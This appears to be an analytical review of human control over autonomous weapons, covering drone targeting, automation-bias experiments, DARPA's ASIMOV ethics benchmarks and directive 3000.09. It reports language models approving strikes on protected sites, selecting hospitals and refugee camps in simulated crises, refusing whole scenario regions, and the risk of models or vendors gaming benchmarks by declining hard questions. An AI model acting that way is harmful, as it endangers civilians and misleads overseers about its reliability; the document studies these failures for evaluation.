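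An attack can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from fighters and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the attack is a crime. Yet it meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because the weapon is doing what the commander wants and the commander can be held responsible. These conditions are also too general to build from directly, so engineers would have to translate them into requirements, as they would any norm in a value hierarchy.

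### A drone that can wait nine hours

The Israeli Harpy NG, which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) discuss in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars without further human action. An officer might launch such a drone at dawn to destroy a radar on an empty hillside. She does not want to kill any children, but at eleven o'clock the enemy could tow the radar into a school playground and switch it on.

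We can test for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the drone's behaviour changes with them. If the radar is silent, the drone has nothing to attack, so it responds to her first reason. If there are children beside the radar, it attacks exactly as it would on the hillside, because it detects radio signals and not children. It therefore fails to track her second reason, even on the hillside, where nobody would notice the failure.

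Tracing depends on what the officer knew. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with the law in this particular place
- how much supervision the mission needs
- whether staff could switch it off at once
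- whether the enemy could tamper with its software
- how well its operators are trained

They doubt that commanders can currently do all this. If our officer knows only that the drone "attacks enemy radars", nobody in her unit satisfies the tracing condition. If she knows that it cannot detect people and launches it anyway, she satisfies that condition, but the drone still fails to track her wish to spare the children.

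Engineers could give the drone a camera and a radio link, so that it shows her the playground and waits for an answer. She could also shorten the flight, which would reduce the risk without a better sensor. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each hour, independent of the others, that the enemy moves the radar next to civilians. Shortening the flight from nine hours to one would cut the total chance from about 37% (1 − 0.95⁹) to 5%. Or she could use the drone only where there are no civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control on roads that keep cyclists away from it.

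### Full autonomy inside a plan

Umbrello (2021) argued in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control* that the debate about "full" autonomy overlooks how armed forces plan attacks and how engineers design weapons. On this account, control comes from both, because planners decide where and against what to use the weapon, and designers make it responsive to the planners' reasons.

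A bombing raid on a cloudy night shows the appeal of this view. Before take-off, specialists identify the target, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a satellite-guided bomb and check the law. The pilot, who cannot see the target, flies to the release area and drops the bomb when the onboard computer recommends it. Replacing this pilot with a machine would remove very little human judgement, because nearly all of it came earlier. Umbrello concludes that full autonomy is not a problem in itself when both kinds of control are in place, and so looks for a middle path in *Designed for Death*, asking which autonomous weapons might be acceptable and when.

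Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for all weapons, but they are much more restrictive. They give the human controller three jobs: to catch the weapon's mistakes, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to make sure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. How much control these jobs require depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. *Filling the Empty Box* adapts a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey, and the two articles together indicate where each level would be enough.

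| Level | Who does what | Where it would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a human chooses one | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a human must approve it | Targets chosen during planning; places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a human can abort | Defences against incoming shells and missiles |
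| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Almost nowhere |

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could allow levels 3 and 4 only by international agreement, for particular weapons and uses. Weapons that are less predictable because they learn, swarm or wait a long time in the air belong nearer the top of the table. The radar-hunting drone would therefore need a human to choose each target.

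Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree with Umbrello about level 5. Umbrello thinks planning and design can keep a fully autonomous weapon under control. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that limits set in advance are insufficient unless they are so tight in space and time that a human reliably chooses the target. The dispute is therefore partly one of degree, and they accept a salvo of missiles fired at one identified line of tanks even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

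Britain's Brimstone missile falls on the other side of their line. In one mode, an operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds its own target inside it. The operator would fire only if the box seemed to contain a target, but the missile still makes the final choice. An early version with only this mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force urgently asked for one that let a person pick the target with a laser.

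Umbrello's argument is stronger for a bombing raid on a building, planned a few hours ahead, but Amoroso and Tamburrini are more convincing about a weapon that waits. However careful the planning was, the officer approved an attack only on a hillside, and nobody reconsidered it when the radar moved to a playground.

### What people do with a machine's advice

At levels 2 to 4, control depends on a person who is willing to disagree with the software. People can rely on the software too much (automation bias) or dismiss it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which faulty automated identification by the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. The established practice was to go with the automated settings.

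To study such mistakes, the researchers surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right about half the time, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

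How often people switched after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge seem to trust AI more than novices or experts. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

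These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and participants could not know that it was wrong half the time. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so deferring to a well-tested adviser was quite sensible. The estimate for experts is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

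Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the civilians in 9.0%. The two groups rejected correct advice almost equally often, at 44.4% and 45.1%.

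The last pair of figures probably overstates distrust of the AI. The AI gave advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, so the cadets should have received it in about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 of the easier rounds. The published analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change, and to count some of that agreement as rejection. The same arithmetic makes over-reliance look worse. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so when it was wrong, the cadets followed it roughly 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The paper's statistical model gives very similar estimates.

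Even so, the cadets did better. They also distinguished more between advisers, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested one as for one still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove military training caused these differences. The cadets were already better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. The model adjusts for that, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

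Senior officers also report trusting AI selectively. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The survey varied several features of an imagined AI system at once to find out which affected trust. Officers trusted AI in strategic decisions more when its purpose was not lethal, it was precise, humans kept some control and there was international oversight. A questionnaire cannot show whether they would be as careful during a real operation.

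### Blaming the pilot who says no

An operator may also be reluctant to stop an attack because of what other people will think. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz tested this with a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the strike or cancels it.

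In the first of three online studies, with 720 participants, 26% said the human pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% said the pilot was wrong to launch. The pattern reversed for the machines, with 20% for cancelling and 28% for launching. Different expectations don't explain the reversal, since in the later studies about 83% thought the human pilot should launch, compared with 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reviewed such research and also concluded that people impose the same norms on humans and machines.

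The researchers attribute this to people seeing the pilot as part of a chain of command, which makes launching easier to excuse and cancelling harder. In the third study, they gave some pilots full authority to decide. On a 100-point scale, participants blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but only 8.5 points more when the pilot had full authority. The difference between these gaps narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

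Another weakness of the comparison between pilots and machines is that the first study excluded participants who denied that a machine could make moral decisions. This removed 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI, so the results describe only people who accept the idea of a moral machine. Attitudes may also depend on which quality people have in mind. In the experiment reported in *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), participants found human experts more morally trustworthy than AI ones but less capable.

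If the finding about pilots holds up, a human veto may be a less reliable safeguard, because the person who holds it may expect more blame for cancelling an attack than for letting it go ahead. A commander could reduce that pressure by stating before the mission that the operator has full authority to cancel, and by not punishing cancellations made in good faith.

### Screens, seconds and training

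In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Software that recommends targets usually shows its recommendation first, so operators may over-rely on it more than the laboratory figures suggest. An interface could follow the experiments' order by showing the operator the image first and the software's label only after the operator has entered one. It should also state how well the software has performed in similar conditions, since the cadets, at least, used this information.

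Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapons to present their data in a form people can understand and to explain why they propose a target. But according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and the most effective designs get users to check the advice independently. For example, an operator may accept a statement that a vehicle "matches a known launcher" without checking it, but could compare the two if shown dated photographs side by side.

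None of these studies measured what happens when the software gives no alert. An operator who has learned to wait for alerts may not notice an ambulance that the software has missed.

Time pressure matters most where the operator has only a veto. If a weapon proposes six targets a minute and an operator needs 30 seconds to check each one, the operator will have checked only 20 of 60 targets after ten minutes. At level 3, the other 40 wait for approval. At level 4, the weapon attacks them unless somebody objects, so two-thirds of the targets are attacked without a human check. Both levels keep a human "in" or "on" the loop, but a designer who thinks about a tired operator would choose level 3 for any target that might contain people. Commanders will feel pressure to choose level 4, since speed is much of the reason for buying the software. According to press reports cited by Kahn and colleagues,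 the US targeting system Maven does in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that people switched more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds could combine less time with a more obscured aircraft, so the result does not show how much a few extra seconds would help.

The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found suggests that a short introductory course could make wary officers overconfident. That is only a guess, because they compared different people and did not train anyone. The evidence for practising with software that makes mistakes is firmer. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when their software has been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Instructors could plant wrong recommendations in exercises and tell trainees afterwards which ones they had approved. Such exercises will matter more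 as the real software improves, because operators will hardly ever see it fail.

### The argument from dignity

Some people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it never hit the wrong target. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on Robert Sparrow, who argues that we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with, even in war. Sparrow thinks killing can be compatible with this when one person decides to kill another. When a machine selects the target, "there is no one who decides" whether that person should live or die, and this absence is itself disrespectful. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that the victim loses any chance to appeal to the humanity they share with the person on the other side.

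The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a machine cannot insult anybody. A robot that follows its program is no more inconsiderate than a lion that hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this treats a decision to kill as only a check on whether the target is legitimate. A simpler answer is that the robot, unlike the lion, is sent by somebody, and the complaint can be about that person.

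A stronger reply is that war already denied people dignity before robots. A cruise missile gives its victims no chance to plead, and the officer who launches it may know only their coordinates. A soldier who shoots a man at a checkpoint out of fear has not considered the man's worth as a human being either. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, most artillery violates it too. If a person only has to choose the target, the dignity argument doesn't rule out an autonomous weapon that an officer sends against a particular convoy, and applies mainly to weapons that search for anyone who fits a description.

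The frightened soldier is the harder case for this reply. He could have hesitated, and soldiers sometimes spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. A programmer could write a rule against shooting men who are asleep, but the rule would have to exist before the man lay down, and it would spare him because he fitted a category. The disagreement is over whether that difference is worth lives. If soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake and robots would kill six, someone who rejects the robots on grounds of dignity has to accept four more deaths. Sparrow's defenders can accept this, as people do when they refuse to torture a prisoner for information that might save lives, though the families of the four might disagree.

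Anyone who objects to killing by machine on grounds of dignity should also object to some weapons that keep a human involved. If an operator approves a target every five seconds, each victim gets about as little human thought as if software had made the decision alone.

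## Testing whether a machine meets military ethical standards

Every design for an ethical military robot comes with a claim about how it will behave. Arkin's governor is supposed to hold fire near a hospital, and a good control screen is supposed to help an officer notice an ambulance. Reading the code cannot show whether they will, because so much depends on trained networks. Arkin's simulated scenarios did not show this either, because the simulator supplied the facts. Testers have to put the machine in realistic situations and record what it does.

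A machine's record of mistakes means little by itself. Flying a drone over empty desert 100 times without a mistake proves less than flying it over a crowded market 100 times with two mistakes. A test therefore has to measure how difficult each situation was as well as what the machine did. It also has to compare the machine's behaviour with a standard, such as the law of war, the commander's orders or the conduct of soldiers in the same position. The behaviour is the easiest part to measure, because a simulator can log every shot.

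### What DARPA asked for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, set out to build a test of whether a machine meets military ethical standards. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, asked for numerical measures of the "ethical difficulty" of a military situation and of a system's readiness to act in it. DARPA chose lethal autonomous weapons as the subject because it considered them the hardest case.

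Teams in the programme must test their benchmarks on existing software whose workings they can inspect. The software must also expose its intermediate steps through "test ports", so that testers can tell whether a drone that hit a school failed to recognise it or recognised it and fired anyway. The programme itself does not build weapons or write weapons software.

The benchmarks start from five principles that the US Defense Department has adopted for AI:

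- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and care.
- **Equitable:** developers take steps to reduce unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology and can audit how developers made it.
- **Reliable:** the system has defined uses, and engineers test it for them.
- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off.

Several of these five describe the developers more than the machine, and a simulated flight cannot show whether engineers kept good records. None of the five mentions civilians, although DARPA also told the teams to work within the law of war and the rules of engagement.

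DARPA wanted the scores to resemble the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s, so a weapon might rate "Responsible 5" and "Governable 8". A separate panel on ethical, legal and social questions advises the teams on how to break down the principles and reviews each round of test results. The panel is only advisory, so DARPA can overrule it.

### Two phases and three pass marks

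The programme has two 12-month phases. In the first, teams turn the principles into measurable quantities, build a simulator and try simple scenarios. The optional second phase adds harder scenarios, including enemies who fake protected status and orders that create dilemmas under the law of war. A government team checks the benchmarks against three pass marks.

| Pass mark | What it measures | Phase one | Phase two |
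|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of situations that the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct level | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | How far the team can cut the number of inputs | None | Not yet set |

Repeatability is the weak point. DARPA defines it by the correct level, but its worked example counts how many of 50 slightly different scenarios receive the same score, so 30 matching scores give a repeatability of 60%. A benchmark that rated every weapon at level 5 would therefore be perfectly repeatable. Defining repeatability by the correct level avoids this problem, but it requires someone to know that level already, which is what the benchmark is supposed to find out.

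### Seven teams

In December 2024, DARPA announced seven contractors for the programme: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The agency requested $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million in 2025, according to The New Republic.

Kitware, a software company, received $3.9 million. It planned to break military values down into behaviour that a simulator can record, then run a system through hundreds of artificial scenarios (Kitware, 2024).

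CoVar's system, GEARS, rates how ethically challenging a scenario is. It derives the rating from knowledge graphs, or networks of linked facts, that represent the situation and the commander's intent. Space Daily reported that CoVar calls this a "mathematics of ethics". For example, a graph might link a truck to a clinic with the label "parked beside", and also link the truck to an order to destroy it.

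The team from Saab and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to change scenarios in small steps and watches for changes in the system's behaviour. Saab compares this to adaptive testing. A tester could move a school 50 metres closer to the target each time and note at what distance, if any, the weapon stops firing.

UNSW works with Arizona State University on the project "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". Deane-Peter Baker, who comes from a humanities school, leads a team that includes lawyers, psychologists and engineers. Baker told UNSW that international discussion of autonomous weapons had stayed very general, while this project would evaluate particular systems.

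The benchmarks are less independent than the number of contracts suggests. Duality, a simulation company, is on Kitware's team and also supplies the simulator that turns CoVar's graphs into scenarios. If that simulator portrays crowds badly, both benchmarks could have the same fault.

### A drone that ignored bystanders

The most complete result so far comes from Kitware's team, in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026). The paper credits DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but it uses ASIMOV's five principles and readiness levels. The team broke the principles down into 43 attributes, then 121 kinds of behaviour, and finally 135 "observables" that software can check, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

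Each observable has a difficulty rating from 0 to 100. For spotting vehicles, the paper's example uses the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The scenario's difficulty is the lowest of these ratings, so that a system never gets credit for a difficulty that may not have mattered. But thick fog at noon then gets the lowest rating in the table, because noon is the easiest time of day. Rain and fog also make a truck harder to see without making it harder to decide whether to attack it, but DARPA had said it wanted to measure ethical reasoning more than object recognition.

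The scoring rule can give a drone a higher score when it fails an observable. Suppose three observables have difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. A drone that passes all three gets a score of 30, the lowest of the three difficulties, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest, the software drops that observable, so the score rises to 50 and confidence falls to about 67%. A procurement officer who looked only at the score would prefer the worse drone, but Diller and colleagues designed the two numbers to be read together.

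Diller and colleagues tried the benchmark on a simple program that flies a small drone in search of targets such as a mobile radar. In 215 simulated configurations, the drone was good at recognising civilians, enemies and objects, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets when civilians were nearby, even in the easier configurations. They concluded that nobody should use the program where bystanders are likely.

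This finding is useful because the drone would have passed a test of vision alone. But the fault was gross, and it was in a simple program that the team had set up itself. The experiment does not show whether the benchmark could distinguish between two well-made weapons, or detect one that protects bystanders in most situations but fails to in a few.

### Who sets the weights

A single score also requires somebody to decide how much each value counts. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, leave this to the user. Their method, from MIT and Saab, searches for the most informative scenarios when each simulation is expensive. The software simulates two scenarios, measures the outcomes and asks a judge which it prefers. It then picks the next pair by adding three quantities:

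value of a scenario = information about outcomes + information about the judge's preferences + how highly the judge would probably rate it

Parashar and colleagues tested the method on power grids, traffic routes and a firefighting drone, not on weapons, and found up to twice as many of the scenarios they were looking for as rival methods did. The judge was usually GPT-4o, a language model given written instructions on what to prioritise. When one imaginary stakeholder cared about reaching poorly served areas and another about cost, the search selected different scenarios for each. The researchers take no position on which criteria are right. A defence ministry could use the method openly and run the test once with a commander's priorities and again with those that residents expressed in a survey, but it could also run the test with only the commander's priorities.

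In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) let software calculate the weights. In their invented example, an autonomous weapon faces two kinds of situation. The first scores 15 for protecting friendly troops and 4 for proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. A higher weighted total means the situation suits the weapon better.

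One method derives weights of 0.54 and 0.46 from how much the scores vary in simulation. With these weights, the first situation has the higher total, with 0.54 × 15 + 0.46 × 4 = 9.94 against 0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.92. Another method compares that variation with an expert's expectations and produces weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which give the second situation the higher total, 9.86 to 4.77.

Proportionality received a weight of 0.93 because its scores varied in a way the expert had not expected. Neither pair of weights reflects how much proportionality matters morally. The first method was meant to give less weight to a measure that varies equally in every situation, but its formula gives such a measure the most weight.

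Akay and colleagues also reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes sense for choosing among options that would all kill the same number of people, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether any of them is acceptable. The paper suggests that a weapon could use the same calculation to decide whether to fire.

### What has come of the programme

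Two 12-month phases starting in late 2024 would end around now, but little information about them is public. The programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results, and does not name any teams that went on to phase two. In April 2026, CoVar (2026) described GEARS as software developed under ASIMOV and planned to use it in another DARPA project, which studies how decision-makers' characters affect their choices.

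DARPA said in 2024 that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but in its call for proposals it expected to require contractors to get permission before publishing. The most informative test would be to score the same weapon on all the benchmarks, since large disagreements would show that at least some of them were measuring the wrong thing. Nobody has published that comparison.

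### Language models and the law of war

Researchers outside the programme have tested language models that might advise commanders. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in each of 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Experts in military law wrote checklists of what the law required, and three language models used them to grade the answers.

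| Model | Refused to answer | Complied with the law | Identified the legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 1.5% | 35.0% | 28.7% |
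| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% | 25.4% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The large commercial models mostly misjudged proportionality in complicated cases, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Li and colleagues think models break the law mainly because they overlook it. Letting five of the models reason before answering raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, which fits that explanation.

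Small models matter because a drone that loses its radio link can use only the computer it carries. Engineers often compress models to fit such computers, but compression cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31% to 7.5%. The compressed model still took about 17 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, which exceeded the five-second limit.

Even the best model handled deception poorly. Its score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with conflicting reports. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. The score measured tactics, not legality, but an adviser that relies on one report in this way could easily approve an attack on the wrong building.

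Li and colleagues also claim that refusing military questions is unrelated to obeying the law, but the three models that refused most often also complied best, which suggests a link. The differences between regions are better evidence for their claim. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar. That looks like a filter for sensitive subjects, and it makes refusals a poor measure of legal judgement.

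The order of the top few models is uncertain. In a check on 27 scenarios, models agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they used the checklists and 71.1% when they didn't. The main study combined three graders, which should reduce errors, but all three were also among the nine models tested. None of this could explain the gap between 92% and 31%. Stronger models have appeared since the tests in January and February 2026, so the top scores are probably out of date.

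### Ninety simulated crises

A model that answers single questions well may behave differently as a conflict develops. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, counting attacks on civilians instead of measuring how far models escalate a crisis. The same model controlled six imaginary nations. In each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, strikes on military bases and strikes on a hospital or a refugee camp.

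GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 times. All three attacked civilian targets, in 16.7% to 66.7% of their runs. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically reliable. Strikes on civilian or dual-use targets were expected to kill an average of 16.5 civilians each in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones.

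Each run contained up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even LLaMA chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time, though a single deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a war crime. The list of targets is a better reason to doubt the results, since no competent military staff would offer a commander "refugee camp" as an option. The models are also old, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The rise over time is the result most worth trying to reproduce with current models, because a test made of single questions could not detect it.

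### Marking without an agreed answer

Drinkall does not claim to mark models against correct answers, because strategic decisions rarely have just one. This is a serious problem for any benchmark. Lawyers will agree that a drone must not shoot a man who has surrendered, but they may disagree about proportionality, and a checklist hides that disagreement because it reflects only its writers' view. A benchmark could report the two kinds of case separately, giving a score where experts agree and the range of expert opinion where they do not. Proportionality would mostly fall into the second group, so the score would leave out the most common type of violation in Li and colleagues' results.

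Comparing machines with soldiers would avoid some of these problems, and Arkin's case for military robots depends on that comparison. But Diller, Li, Drinkall and their colleagues tested only machines. Without soldiers' scores on the same scenarios, nobody can tell whether a tired lieutenant would score above or below 92%.

Asaro's objection, as he told The New Republic, is that ethics "isn't quantitative". He said people develop moral character over a lifetime by making some bad decisions and learning from them, which is nothing like practising a game billions of times.

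The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said that DARPA did not know whether the goal was possible, but that the stakes were too high not to try. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that she was not claiming a computer could capture ethics, but she thought it would be useful to show more definitively whether one can.

Asaro is right about character, but testers don't have to measure character to test a weapon. They can count how often it fires on people who have surrendered, which is useful to know whatever ethics turns out to be. His objection is stronger against the programme's language. A rating of "Responsible 5" sounds like a judgement of character, but it summarises logged behaviour using weights that somebody chose. Crootof's answer also depends on DARPA publishing failures as readily as successes.

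### Gaming the score

RTX and Lockheed Martin make weapons and are helping to write the test for them. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that this sounded like a headline from a satirical newspaper. Asked by the magazine whether he worried that contractors might set the ethical terms for their own weapons, Asaro replied that "they do anyway". Even an honest company would tune its software to a familiar benchmark. To limit this, the government could keep some scenarios secret and change them often. It would also have to count refusals and failures properly. Li and colleagues calculated compliance only on the questions a model answered, so declining hard questions could improve a model's score.

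An officer whose drone has scored well may also stop asking whether it suits a particular village, and a government may cite the score in its defence after a massacre. Diller and colleagues hope instead that scores will help hold people accountable when they misuse a system. Both could happen, because a score, like a legal adviser's opinion, counts against a commander who ignores it and helps to excuse one who relies on it.

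Passing a test is stronger evidence when the test includes more trials. Suppose a weapon completes 215 simulated missions without attacking a civilian. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/215, or 1.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would attack civilians in about 14 of 1,000 real missions. Simulators can run many thousands of trials cheaply, which can lower this upper limit, but only for the situations that testers thought to simulate.

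Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot show whether a physical off-switch works or how well the hardware resists tampering. DARPA planned to compare the simulators with real sensor data in the second phase. That would show whether a simulated truck looks like a real one on an infrared camera, but not whether simulated villagers run, hide and surrender as frightened people do.

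## What armed forces and states have adopted

Armed forces have started using weapons with onboard AI, though no one has agreed on how to test them. No state has publicly required a theorem prover, an ethical governor or a responsibility advisor in its weapons. The rules states have adopted are mostly for people, and set out such things as who must approve a weapon and what its operators must be able to switch off. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as to all others, but no treaty deals with them specifically.

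### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a building next door and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. The New York Times reported in August that nobody was steering it. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of that report, operators had sent the drone to this petrol station. Its AI then selected what to hit, probably the propane tanks.

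The evidence comes mostly from wreckage. The drone seems to have had no antenna for remote control, but that alone proves little, because it could have been following a programmed route. The stronger evidence is a small Nvidia computer of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that the computer's software was unencrypted, which let investigators find pictures of terrain and code for recognising certain objects, including propane tanks.

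Rzeczpospolita's account of the code covers how the drone recognised targets but mentions nothing that would make it hold fire when people were nearby. A governor like Arkin's would have needed a rule about bystanders, a camera that could find them and an armed force that wanted the rule. Local officials believe the Russians have been testing such drones on petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as on military targets. The drone may therefore have done roughly what its makers intended. Any moral judgement came from the people who chose propane tanks as targets and sent the drone into a city.

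Experts have not settled whether this was a fully autonomous attack. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. She also cautioned, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

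With many earlier drones, an operator picked an object and the AI only steered the last stretch. Whether the drone in Zaporizhzhia was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose where to strike, but if it was a propane tank, the software selected it, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon.

Claims about Ukrainian weapons are just as hard to check. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* cites a report from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their communications link, had on their own found and attacked targets and killed Russian soldiers. The source was a Ukrainian drone developer, who may have had commercial reasons for making the claim. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public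 information often does not show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. A video of a drone hitting a lorry, for example, looks the same whether or not somebody approved the strike. Simpler autonomous weapons, such as the radar-hunting Harpy NG, have existed for years, so the dispute is mainly about drones that use AI to pick targets by sight.

### The American directive

The United States has some of the most detailed public rules on these weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. It does not mean that a person must approve each attack.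 Michael Horowitz, who later published the aircraft-identification experiments, was then a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that the revised directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

Most of the directive's force comes from its review process:

1. Before formal development begins, three senior officials must approve the weapon: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
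2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
3. Before troops receive the weapon, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
4. If anyone later makes a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the process starts again.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden attack. The Phalanx gun would normally qualify, since it guards a ship with a crew aboard. To be exempt, these defences may select only "materiel" targets, so a gun that automatically shot at people approaching a base would need the senior review. The exemption is close to what Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow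 at level 4 of their scale.

Whether a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would need the senior review depends on what counts as its target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the directive's definition is based on the human's role in targeting, not on the hardware. The drone would be semi-autonomous and could skip the review if an officer's choice of a petrol station counted as selecting the target, but it would need approval twice if the software's choice of a tank counted instead. People trying to field a weapon quickly have an obvious reason to prefer the first reading.

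The directive divides moral judgement between the officials and engineers who decide what the weapon will be able to do and the commander, who must use it with care and obey the law of war. It leaves none to the machine. Parts of it resemble user-centred design. The system must have controls that trained operators can easily understand, show them its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

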